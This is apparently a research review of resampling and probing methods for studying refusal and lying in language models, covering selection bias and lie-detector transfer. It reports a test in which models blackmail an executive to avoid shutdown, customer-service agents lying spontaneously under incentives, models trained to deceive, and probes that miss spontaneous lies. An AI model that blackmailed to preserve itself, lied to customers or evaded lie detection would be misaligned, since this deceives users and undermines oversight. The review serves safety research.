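Studies of other tasks suggest that sharp changes are common. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced this kind of resampling at the token level and reported single tokens after which GPT-3.5 suddenly became confident in an answer. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) resampled two models on multiple-choice questions, up to 1,000 times at each point. With this many samples, the probability of each answer changed smoothly or not at all along most of the text and jumped abruptly at a few forking points. The error shrank with the number of samples almost exactly as the formula predicts, so most of the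 apparent fluctuation in smaller samples was sampling noise.

Bigelow and colleagues then reduced the number of continuations needed by detecting the forking points and pooling neighbouring positions between them. When they resampled at every fourth token, five continuations per point with this method were about as accurate as 25 without it, and 30 were about as accurate as 100. The method did slightly worse than the raw data near the largest jumps, which researchers studying refusal would most want to find. They did not test it on refusals.

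### Measuring the importance of a sentence

A sentence can come just before the outcome settles without having caused it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured a sentence's importance by comparing runs that contain it with runs in which the model wrote something else at the same point. They studied a distilled 14-billion-parameter model on ten mathematics problems that it solved 25 to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence.

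If S is the original sentence and T is the one that the model writes in its place, then

importance of S = D[ p(answer | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(answer | S) ].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D[ p ‖ q ] = sum over answers a of p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) ).

Applied to refusal with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses 90% of the time after sentence S and 50% of the time after a different sentence. The importance of S is

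0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

An importance of 0 would mean the sentence made no difference. The measure has no sign, so a sentence that lowered refusal from 50% to 10% would also score 0.51.

The condition on T matters because the model often replaces S with a paraphrase, and comparing S with a paraphrase would make even a crucial idea look unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only replacements whose similarity to S, as measured by a separate language model, was lower than that of a typical pair of sentences in their data.

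Sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered an earlier step were more important than those in which it recalled facts or calculated. One problem was to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until, in its thirteenth sentence, it proposed converting the number to decimal. Most continuations from there reached the right answer, 19. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, missed this sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the calculation that the sentence led to.

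### Why removed content comes back

Replacing a sentence leaves the prompt and the earlier reasoning unchanged. Whatever made the model likely to write that sentence is still there, so the model may express the same idea a few sentences later. The original measure would then count the idea as absent from runs that contain it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by resampling repeatedly until the idea stayed away. They call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. Their revised importance measure uses only runs in which no later sentence resembles the original:

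revised importance of S = D[ p(answer | no sentence from T onwards resembles S) ‖ p(answer | S) ].

The researchers applied the method to a test in which a model manages a company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Statements about the model's need to survive disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them and had almost no effect on the outcome, with an importance of 0.001 to 0.003. Statements that formed a plan had a larger effect.

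Filtering runs by their later sentences removes part of the protection against confounding that random sampling provides. The replacement sentence is sampled at random, but whether the idea returns depends on how the run develops. A run that has already turned towards accepting the shutdown is unlikely to include a plan for blackmail. Runs without such a plan would therefore contain less blackmail even if writing the plan down had no effect.

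The same bias should make statements about survival look more important than they are, so their near-zero score is more convincing. But the score still covers only what the model writes. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal states may not match its text, so a concern with survival could influence the model without appearing in the trace.

They also found that sentences have more effect when the model would plausibly have written them at that point. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, and sentences taken from other traces, mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences with similar meanings that were sampled from the model in context had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model ignored handwritten sentences more often. If an edit has little effect, it may therefore be only because the new sentence didn't fit the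 context.

Some influences are spread across the text. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first few sentences of the trace to a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, repeating this with more and more of the trace. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they moved more sentences. The hint had biased many small steps, so searching for one decisive sentence would have failed.

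### Wording, meaning and internal causes

The sampler randomises whole sentences, so meaning and wording vary together. Bogdan and colleagues discard replacements that are close in meaning to the original, which makes sense if the outcome depends on meaning rather than wording. But Yamaguchi and colleagues found openings with similar meanings that led to opposite outcomes, and such a filter would probably discard those comparisons.

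Averaging over many wordings is one way to isolate the effect of a sentence's meaning. To study how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues sampled 500 traces for each version of a résumé, grouped the sentences by meaning into 32 clusters, and measured how much the chance of an interview changed, on average, after a sentence from each cluster. Sentences calling the applicant overqualified were among the most common that pushed the model towards rejection. The same method could show whether a type of opening leads to refusal however it is worded, or only when it uses certain words.

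Proving that a sentence affects refusal does not identify which components read the sentence and turn it into a refusal. Bogdan and colleagues looked for internal counterparts of such effects and found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have more influence on later ones, but the correlation was weak (0.22), and attention also depended on a sentence's position in the trace. The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results correlated with those from resampling at only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together, and blocking attention may put the model into states it would not normally reach.

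In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that the more uncertain a model is at a given token, the more easily steering its activations can change the outcome. This suggests that the activations carry information about outcomes the model could still reach, but it doesn't identify the components involved.

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed refusal directions from ordinary runs, then removed them to test whether they cause refusal. They computed one direction at the end of the prompt by comparing prompts that a model consistently refused with those it consistently answered. They computed the other from the reasoning by comparing traces that always led to refusal with traces that always led to an answer. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, removing a direction raised the average score to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on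 the model and the direction. Removal worked less reliably than in chat models without reasoning, and it typically lowered scores on unrelated reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. In GPT-OSS-20B, removing the end-of-prompt direction also left 40% of the traces unfinished.

Part of the reason may be that the text the model has already written influences whether it refuses. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that steering affected refusal in the distilled Llama model less when they kept the original trace than when the model wrote a new one.

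The direction from the reasoning also doesn't make full use of the lottery. It pools traces from different prompts, so it can reflect the topics of the refused requests as well as the refusal. A cleaner version would subtract within each prompt first:

direction = average over prompts of (mean activation in refusing traces − mean activation in complying traces).

Anything that depends on the prompt alone would then cancel out. The words of the traces would still differ, so the researcher would have to compute the direction soon after the fork, before the model has written that it will refuse. The researcher would also have to check that the direction works for openings that are worded differently. This design can use only prompts whose outcome differs between samples.

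## What goes wrong when only the prompts that flip are studied?

Repeated sampling gives a clean comparison only for prompts that the model refuses on some runs and answers on others. A researcher who studies only those prompts has selected them by their outcomes, so they may not be typical of other prompts, and some may only appear to flip.

### Which prompts flip?

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request under 20 settings (four temperatures with five random seeds each), which produced 70,080 replies in all. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help with warnings, or compliance. A prompt flipped if its 20 replies did not all get the same label, and it was unstable if fewer than 16 of them shared the most common label. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, the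 results were:

| Model | Prompts that flipped | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% |

Some of these flips may reflect the change in temperature rather than random sampling. In an October 2026 revision, Larsen therefore also counted flips within each temperature. On average, 19.4% of prompts flipped at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, 5 to 12% flipped, depending on the model.

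Copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics or book passages, were by far the least stable. Of 112 such requests, 89.3% were unstable. Requests about self-harm were the most stable, although there were only 15.

These figures don't show what share of all unstable prompts concerned copyright, because they exceed the reported totals. The 89.3% amounts to 100 prompts, but Llama had only 91 unstable prompts in total with Claude as the judge. It had 125 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, but three of the categories alone add up to 132. Larsen doesn't name the judge used for the category figures. Copyright requests are probably still heavily over-represented, since Larsen reports that they made up most of the least stable prompts.

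### An effect that is local to these prompts

An instrument can be used to estimate an effect only for the cases whose treatment it changes. The draft lottery, for example, gives the effect of military service only for men who would not have volunteered. Angrist and Krueger call this the local average treatment effect. Resampling doesn't change the outcome for prompts that the model always refuses or always answers, so a comparison of samples covers only the prompts that it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

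A mechanism found this way may therefore handle borderline copyright requests, while the model may refuse requests for help with violence through a different mechanism. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for separate mechanisms. It grouped models' refusals by phrasing, and refusals of intellectual-property requests formed a different cluster from refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm. But one mechanism could produce both kinds of wording.

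Joad and colleagues removed directions inside the models, each computed from a single kind of refusal, and tested the effect on a common pool of refused prompts. In 27 of 33 combinations of direction and model, this eliminated fewer than a quarter of the refusals. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 70 to 87%. A direction computed from one narrow group of prompts can therefore miss much of what produces refusal on other prompts, even though the kinds of refusal have a good deal in common. None of the 11 kinds was copyright, so the study doesn't show whether this holds for copyright requests, which flip most. A researcher could test this by computing a direction from copyright requests that flip and checking whether removing it affects refusals of clearly harmful requests.

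The local effect may still be the one that matters. Angrist and Krueger point out that the people a natural experiment covers are often of interest, as draftees are to a government considering conscription. Similarly, a developer who wants a model to treat copyright requests consistently needs to know specifically about the prompts that flip.

Reading an estimate as a local average also requires monotonicity, meaning the instrument pushes every case in the same direction or not at all. A low draft number could make a man more likely to serve but not less likely. Changing a prompt's language may violate this condition. Suppose translation turns 30 refusals into answers and 10 answers into refusals. Refusals fall by 20, but 40 prompts flipped, and the two groups may have flipped for different reasons.

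### How selection creates false patterns

Choosing cases by their outcome can also make unrelated causes look related. Suppose that a model has two possible faults. Fault A weakens its harm signal, and fault B stops later layers from turning the signal into a refusal. Each occurs in 20% of harmful requests, independently of the other, and either one is enough to make the model answer. Out of 100 requests, we would expect:

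| | Fault B | No fault B |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault A** | 4 (answered) | 16 (answered) |
| **No fault A** | 16 (answered) | 64 (refused) |

A researcher who studies only the 36 failures finds fault A in 20 of them (56%). Fault A is present in four of the 20 failures with fault B (20%) and in all 16 failures without fault B. The correlation between the two faults is −0.8 among the failures and zero among all requests. The negative correlation arises only because the 64 requests with neither fault are missing, but the researcher might mistake it for evidence that the faults are substitutes or belong to two distinct types of request.

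Failure is a common effect of both faults, which makes it what statisticians call a collider. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins argue in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* that many apparently different selection biases come from conditioning on a common effect. One of their examples is a badly chosen control group.

Studying only the prompts that flip produces another version of the problem. In a simple example, every prompt has a harm signal and a pull towards helping, each with a strength from 1 to 5, and all 25 combinations are equally common. The model refuses if the harm signal is stronger, answers if the pull is stronger, and flips, refusing half the time, if they are equal. Across all prompts, the refusal rate rises from 10% at the weakest harm signal to 90% at the strongest.

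Among the prompts that flip, the refusal rate is 50% however strong the harm signal is, so the signal appears to have no effect even though it does cause refusal. The signal also appears to be perfectly correlated with the pull towards helping, but only because the selected prompts are those where the two are equal.

Comparing runs of the same prompt avoids this particular error, since both strengths are fixed before the reply begins. But selection can still distort the size of an effect. Suppose that a model refuses 90% of the time after one opening sentence and 50% of the time after another, a difference of 40 points. A researcher makes one run with each opening for every prompt and keeps only the prompts whose two runs end differently:

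| Outcome of the two runs | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Refusal after the first opening only | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% |
| Refusal after the second opening only | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% |
| Same outcome in both (discarded) | 50% |

Among the remaining prompts, the model refused 90% of the time after the first opening and 10% after the second. Selection therefore makes the apparent effect 80 points, twice the true one. If the openings had made no difference, the apparent effect would still have been zero after selection, because the two kinds of mixed pair would have been equally common.

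Selection can also bias instrumental-variable estimates. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* warns that a genetic variant used as an instrument may be as good as random in the population but not in a selected sample. *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (Elwert and Segarra, 2020) analyses the bias that results from conditioning on the treatment itself. A researcher who translated requests at random and then kept only those with a weak harm signal would be conditioning on the treatment.

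### How large is the distortion in practice?

An experiment on a different question gives some idea of how selecting prompts can affect results. Some studies that test whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind its answer include only questions that the model answered correctly. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) examined how much this restriction changes the score.

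They gave models arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value in each, and checked whether the model reached the new correct answer. GLM-5.3 did so on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of those whose original version it had solved. Let C be 1 if the model solved the original and A be 1 if it solved the changed version. The gap between the two scores is then exactly

selection gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

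where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. For GLM-5.3, this is 0.038 / 0.515 = 0.074, or 7.4 points. The formula needs no assumptions about causes. It shows that the restriction is harmless only if success on the original is unrelated to the result being measured, or if the model solves everything.

The gap was also positive in three other models, at 1.6 to 6.0 points, but only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant on its own. Part of the gap arises because a model is more likely to solve both versions of an easier problem. Pan and Pan also describe a collider that could produce such a gap, in which a model reaches some answers by a shortcut instead of by reasoning. They detected no shortcuts in their main runs, so their results show selection bias but don't show that this collider caused it.

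### Flips that don't come back

Another error comes from picking prompts based on a few samples of each. Some will have flipped by luck and will look more stable when sampled again, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose a model refuses 900 prompts 98% of the time and another 100 prompts 50% of the time. With five samples per prompt, about 94 of the 100 evenly balanced prompts will flip, but so will about 86 of the 900 nearly stable ones. Almost half of the selected prompts are therefore not borderline. The model complied with these 86 prompts about one time in five in the samples used to select them, but it would comply only one time in fifty in new samples.

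The remedy is to sample the chosen prompts again and analyze only the new samples. This matters for any study that selects highly variable prompts, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did with reasoning models. In the example with two openings, resampling would also bring the apparent effect back from 80 points to 40.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) shows that many flips can disappear in a rerun. The study tested three small models at temperature zero for labels that changed when the server processed a prompt in a different batch. Of 55 selected cases, only 22 changed again in a rerun, and only 15 of those changed in the original direction. The rerun can't separate luck from scoring errors or differences in the server. But when Kadadekar switched to arithmetic that doesn't depend on the batch, none of the 55 changed, so the flips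 that recurred came from the batch-dependent arithmetic.

### Flips made by the judge

The judge can also record a flip when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidate flips by hand and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as when the model refused both times but in different words. One reviewer made these decisions, so the exact number is uncertain.

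Larsen detected some of the judge's errors without a human reviewer. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 produced identical text under all five seeds for 154 prompts, but the judge, Claude, gave mixed labels to the identical responses for nine of them. So at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero were false. If the judge had been equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would have produced about 51 false flips, though an estimate from nine cases is very rough. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels on only one of the 643 prompts with identical responses.

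Taking more samples makes this problem worse, because one wrong label is enough to create a flip. If a judge mislabels 1% of replies at random, the chance that a perfectly stable prompt appears to flip in 20 samples is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

That is close to the flip rate Larsen reports for Gemma. Real errors probably cluster on ambiguous replies, so they would affect fewer prompts. A stricter criterion, such as requiring at least five replies that differ from the majority, is much less sensitive to occasional errors.

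Judges also disagree about which replies count as refusals. Claude and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same label to 89.1% of 35,005 replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. In the largest group of disagreements, about two in five, Llama labeled the reply a refusal and Claude labeled it partial help. On average across the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped with three labels, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as refusal.

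Keeping only the replies on which both judges agreed reduced the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5% in the two models whose replies both had labelled. This filter also selects on the outcome. Larsen warns against treating the difference as judge error, because the filter keeps replies that both judges mislabelled in the same way and discards replies that really are borderline.

Random labeling errors mostly weaken the signal. If a fifth of the flips are false, and their responses labeled as refusals and compliances don't really differ, the difference in means shrinks by about a fifth. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If a judge regularly labels cautious answers as refusals, the resulting direction may represent caution, and new samples won't correct this because the judge will repeat the mistake.

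### Keeping stable prompts as controls

Selecting cases by their outcome can be legitimate if the researcher also samples cases with the other outcome. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) use data on wars in which only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries were of pairs at war. They show that researchers can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs with little loss of information, provided they correct for the sampling.

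Here the cases would be prompts that flip and the controls would be a random sample of stable prompts. To recover an average for the full set, the researcher weights each prompt by

weight = 1 / probability of keeping a prompt of that kind.

In an invented example, 250 of 1,000 prompts flip. The researcher keeps all of these and 150 of the 750 stable ones, so each stable prompt gets a weight of 5. Suppose that restoring some internal state raises refusal by 30 points in the prompts that flip and by 2 points in the stable ones:

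| Prompts in the average | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Flips only | 30 points |
| Flips and controls, unweighted | 19.5 points |
| Flips and controls, weighted | 9 points |

Only the last figure describes the full set of 1,000.

The controls must come from the same population as the cases. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the sample because they sought care and took the right tests. Comparing copyright requests that flip with violent requests that are consistently refused would have the same flaw, because any difference between them could come from the subject matter instead of stability.

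Stable copyright requests could serve as controls, but Larsen's figures imply there were only about 12, and any conclusion would apply only to copyright requests. King and Zeng's own solution has a similar limitation. It takes the controls from people who had the same test but turned out to be healthy, which gives valid results, but only for people who get tested.

Weighting corrects only for selection on variables the researcher has measured. When Pan and Pan reweighted the correctly solved problems by their number of operations, a rough measure of difficulty, they removed only 23 to 34% of the selection gap. Breen and Ermisch, in *Using inverse probability weighting to address post-outcome collider bias*, likewise find that weighting gives the right answer only in specific situations. If the model always refuses a prompt, there are no complying runs to weight and compare with the refusals,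 so the researcher has to study stable prompts by intervention.

A smaller effect in stable prompts doesn't mean they use a different mechanism. Suppose an intervention divides the odds of refusal by about 7.4 on every prompt. A prompt that the model refused 50% of the time would fall to 12%, while one that it refused 99% of the time would fall only to 93%. Measuring the odds of refusal as well as the percentage helps to distinguish a weak effect from a prompt that is merely far from the boundary.

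Studying only the prompts that flip doubles the difference in percentage points in the example with two openings, but it leaves the odds ratio unchanged. The odds of refusal were 9 to 1 after the first opening and 1 to 1 after the second, a ratio of 9. The selected pairs give the same ratio, because 45% of all pairs had a refusal only after the first opening and 5% only after the second. This relies on the odds ratio being the same for every prompt, which is doubtful if different requests use different mechanisms.

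Prompts that flip can still be a good place to look for candidate mechanisms. *Polygenic risk scores in human genetics for study design discovery and translation* makes a similar point about patients who fall ill despite a low genetic risk. Studying them can help researchers discover causes, but effects estimated within such a group may be distorted. A study of flips should therefore report how many prompts the researcher tested, how many flipped, what they were about, and which judge, temperature and number of samples the researcher used to decide whether a prompt had flipped, so that readers know which prompts the contrast covers. A researcher has to intervene on prompts that never flipped to learn whether the same mechanism handles them.

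## Do spontaneous lies reveal more than instructed ones?

A lie is usually harder to recognise than a refusal because it can look exactly like an honest mistake. Most research on lying in language models counts a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it to be false. Researchers therefore have to find out what the model believed before they can compare its lies with its honest answers.

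Many researchers simplify the problem by instructing a model to lie about something it knows. They can collect as many lies as they want this way, but every lie also follows an instruction. Models sometimes lie without being told to, for instance when the truth would cost their operator money. Comparing these spontaneous lies with honest replies gives a natural contrast, but the lies are rarer and harder to label.

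### Telling lies from mistakes

Suppose a researcher computes the difference in means between true answers and 100 false ones, of which 70 are lies and 30 are mistakes. The result is

measured difference = 0.7 × (lies − true answers) + 0.3 × (mistakes − true answers).

If the model tends to be unsure when it makes a mistake, this direction will partly represent uncertainty. Collecting more answers won't help, because they will include mistakes at the same rate.

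To check that a model knows the truth, researchers usually ask it the question before testing whether it lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and then prompted it to lie about them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) sampled five answers to each question in a set on well-known facts and discarded the questions that the model got wrong. Another approach is to state the truth in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to remember it.

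*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) combines both safeguards in a customer-service benchmark. A model acts as a company's agent and talks to a simulated customer, who may be owed something such as a refund. Before the conversation, the same model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. Only cases it answers correctly count towards its lying rate. Models passed this check in 89 to 100% of the cases where the customer was owed something. When they had no incentive to lie, they made false claims in at most 2.1% of the scored conversations.

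The check covers only what the customer is owed. An agent may also invent a fee or a deadline, and the check can't show whether the agent knew these were false. In about a third of the conversations with a spontaneous lie, the agent told the customer at some point about the remedy they were owed. Excluding conversations where the agent disclosed the remedy lowers the average rate of spontaneous lying from 21.9% to 14.7%, and of instructed lying from 63.3% to 52.1%.

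A correct answer to a neutral question also doesn't prove that the model is using what it knows when it says something else. A model that answers correctly in English but wrongly in another language would pass such a check, yet it isn't lying. The customer-service study therefore examined activations in two models while they followed an instruction to deny that a customer was eligible. In Qwen3.5-27B, the activations at the end of the question still distinguished eligible customers from ineligible ones, but this signal fell sharply as the reply began. Llama-3.1-8B showed no comparable signal at the question. The pilot had only 16 scenarios, and the study doesn't treat the signal as a direct measure of belief.

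It is hardest to verify that a model knows a statement is false when it was trained to make that statement. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe otherwise, may have come to believe the claim, or may have learned to produce the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models trained to deceive or hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

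They then trained 13 models and checked the models' written reasoning for hidden beliefs. Some were trained to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. To test whether this was more than a reflex, they gave the models new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the trained gender in 78% of cases, and those based on an earlier version did so in 60%.

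Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this method has a built-in bias. Proving that a model secretly believes something is a form of lie detection, so the test set can contain only lies that some method already detects. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored well on these lies (82%), partly because the researchers had selected them by reading the same reasoning.

Role-play makes it unclear what counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model playing a character may sincerely adopt the character's beliefs, in which case its false statements aren't lies. Von Klinski and colleagues instead judge lies against what the model says as its ordinary assistant self, so a model playing a flat-earther lies when it denies that the Earth is round. They argue that the user sees the same falsehood whatever the model's internal reason for it. The choice of definition determines which runs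 count as lies in a natural contrast.

### What an instruction adds

The customer-service benchmark runs the same cases with two kinds of pressure. In one, the agent gets a private note that refunds count against its performance. In the other, the prompt instructs it to deny the remedy and give a false reason. With a customer who was distrustful from the start, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 6 of 64 conversations (9.38%) under the incentive and 56 of 64 (87.50%) under the instruction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lying rate rose from 53.12% to 85.94%, while GPT-5.5 did not lie in any scored conversation under either condition. The average lying rate across 18 models was about a quarter under the incentive and 69% under the instruction.

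A study of only instructed lies would make Gemini and DeepSeek look similar, although DeepSeek lied far more readily without an instruction. Instructed lying mostly measures whether a model can deceive and will do so when asked.

Instructed lies also used a wider range of tactics. The study checked 4,000 lies for five tactics, such as inventing a policy, leaving out the remedy or pressing the customer to wait. Instructed lies used 3.0 of these on average and spontaneous ones 2.6. But the instructed prompt also gives the agent a role and worked examples, and in the refund cases it suggests excuses, such as a system limitation. The study acknowledges that it compares whole prompts and doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. Some of the extra tactics may have come from the examples.

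The incentive prompt also contains instructions. In the refund cases, it tells the agent to avoid paying cash "by any means available". The prompt never mentions lying, but a model could reasonably take this as permission to lie.

### Do detectors transfer between the two?

If spontaneous and instructed lies share a mechanism, a probe trained on one kind might detect the other. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt described a scenario and stated a fact. A typical spontaneous prompt gives the model the job of compiling a factory's safety logs, and states that a faulty guard injured a worker and that reporting this will bring heavy fines. A user then asks whether the guard caused an injury. The instructed prompts instead told the model to answer honestly or to deceive.

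Luikham trained probes either on the model's replies or on the last token of the prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so guessing gives 50%:

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies | Instructed replies | 100% |
| Spontaneous replies | Instructed replies | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous replies | Spontaneous replies | 93.4% |
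| Last token of instructed prompts | Spontaneous replies | 89.3% |
| Last token of spontaneous prompts | Last token of spontaneous prompts | 53.0% |

Probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred almost perfectly to instructed ones. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, partly because spontaneous lies are harder for any probe to detect. The transferred probes kept 98% and 96% of the best accuracy on each kind of lie, a small gap.

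The asymmetry is much clearer when the probes must also classify lies by type. Probes trained on spontaneous lies correctly classified all instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

The last row of the table shows little sign of a spontaneous lie before the reply began. The model may not have decided to lie by then. If it lies in only some of the replies sampled from a prompt, no probe of the prompt could predict which ones, as with refusals. The decision might also be present in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

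*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse transfer. The researchers collected truthful and deceptive replies to the same scenarios from Llama models. They usually got the deceptive replies by adding an instruction to deceive, but some came without one. They tested two detectors on each model, one trained on the model's own replies and one on replies written by people or other models.

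Models may lie spontaneously only in certain kinds of scenario, and a detector could score well by recognising those scenarios. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore compared each lie with a truthful reply to the same scenario:

paired score = share of pairs in which the lie gets the higher lie score.

Guessing gives 0.5. For instructed lies, the paired scores were 0.90 to 1.00. For spontaneous lies, they were close to chance in three of four cases:

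| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous lies among all lies tested | 271 of 2,979 | 122 of 2,928 |
| Paired score, detector trained on the model's own replies | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Paired score, detector trained on other replies | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Spontaneous lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

The overall scores hid this failure because over 90% of the lies were instructed. With all lies pooled, the detectors separated lies from truthful replies with an AUC of 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one.

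Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it misses are subtle. Many mislead by omission, euphemism or selective emphasis, and some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply. In one example, a religious leader asks an AI system whether his charity's shipments have been safe, when an audit has found that several carried hidden explosives past the charity's checks. The truthful and deceptive replies disclose this in nearly the same words, and the detector gives them almost the same score.

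That example also casts doubt on the labels. The reply labelled truthful first says that all shipments arrived without incident, and the reply labelled deceptive never says this. A detector that can't separate the two replies may not be wrong.

Mislabelling would have to be very common to explain the results by itself. Suppose that a detector scores 0.95 on pairs with a real lie and 0.5 on pairs without one. If a share m of the pairs contains no real lie, then

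paired score = 0.95 × (1 − m) + 0.5 × m.

A score of 0.72 would require m to be about 51%, and a score of 0.61 would require about 76%. The judge agreed with human labels on 86% of replies, which suggests that m is lower, although labelling errors make up a larger share of the labelled lies when real lies are rare. Some mixture of wrong labels, subtle lies and a real failure of the detector seems most likely.

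The two studies probably reached such different results partly because they kept different lies. Luikham used a judge to filter the spontaneous replies and dropped those that mixed types of deception equally, which may have left clearer cases. In Luikham, the honest and deceptive replies also came from different scenarios, so the probes could have used differences between scenarios that the paired score removes. Running both detectors on one set of paired replies would show how much these choices matter.

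### Truth and obedience

Instructed lies create another problem for detectors, because a probe can learn how the model responds to instructions instead of whether its answer is true. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes for this. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Filtering and a check by hand left 8,916 replies.

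Most probes seemed to work when each reply stayed with its original prompt. But the prompt alone then reveals which replies are false. The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false reply after the character's prompt. They also built an obedience test, in which the true answer breaks a formatting rule and the false one follows it. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUCs of three earlier probes and a new one were:

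| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Character's prompt for both | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Truthful and deceptive replies to the same scenario | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, including true answers that disobey | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

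A score near zero means the probe ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order. These probes scored obedient false answers as honest and disobedient true ones as dishonest. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to be honest, so dishonesty and rule-breaking may have become linked internally.

The new probe avoids this confounder with the remedy Devbunova used for format. Some of its training prompts require a wrong answer, so truth and obedience no longer go together. Its success on the obedience test is unsurprising given this training, but its high score on the characters' replies suggests that the change also helps elsewhere. The probe may still detect false statements rather than lies. The researchers wrote its training answers into the model's context instead of letting the model choose them. They also tested it only on questions the model could answer correctly,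 so the tests can't show whether it would ignore an honest mistake.

Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two others, but only 0.17 when both replies followed the character's prompt.

Cooney and colleagues compared the same deceptive behaviour with and without an instruction to deceive. A model hid its knowledge of the user's gender either because a system prompt told it to or because it had been trained on examples, with no such prompt. Their follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 85% on the prompted version. Its median was 81% on ordinary prompted lies and 65% on trained lies of all kinds. Two other detectors fell from 85% to 52% and 50%, but they also did poorly when a prompt told the model to hide the user's gender. Their failure therefore seems to come from the kind of deception, while the follow-up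 probe's decline is consistent with an effect of training.

These trained lies aren't spontaneous, and fine-tuning changes much more than whether an instruction is present. But they show that success at detecting instructed lies is a poor guide to success at detecting others. Even the success on instructed lies may be overstated. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the code for one well-known probe set its threshold, and correcting it cut the reported detection rate from 96% to 73.2%.

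### Where spontaneous lies are weak evidence

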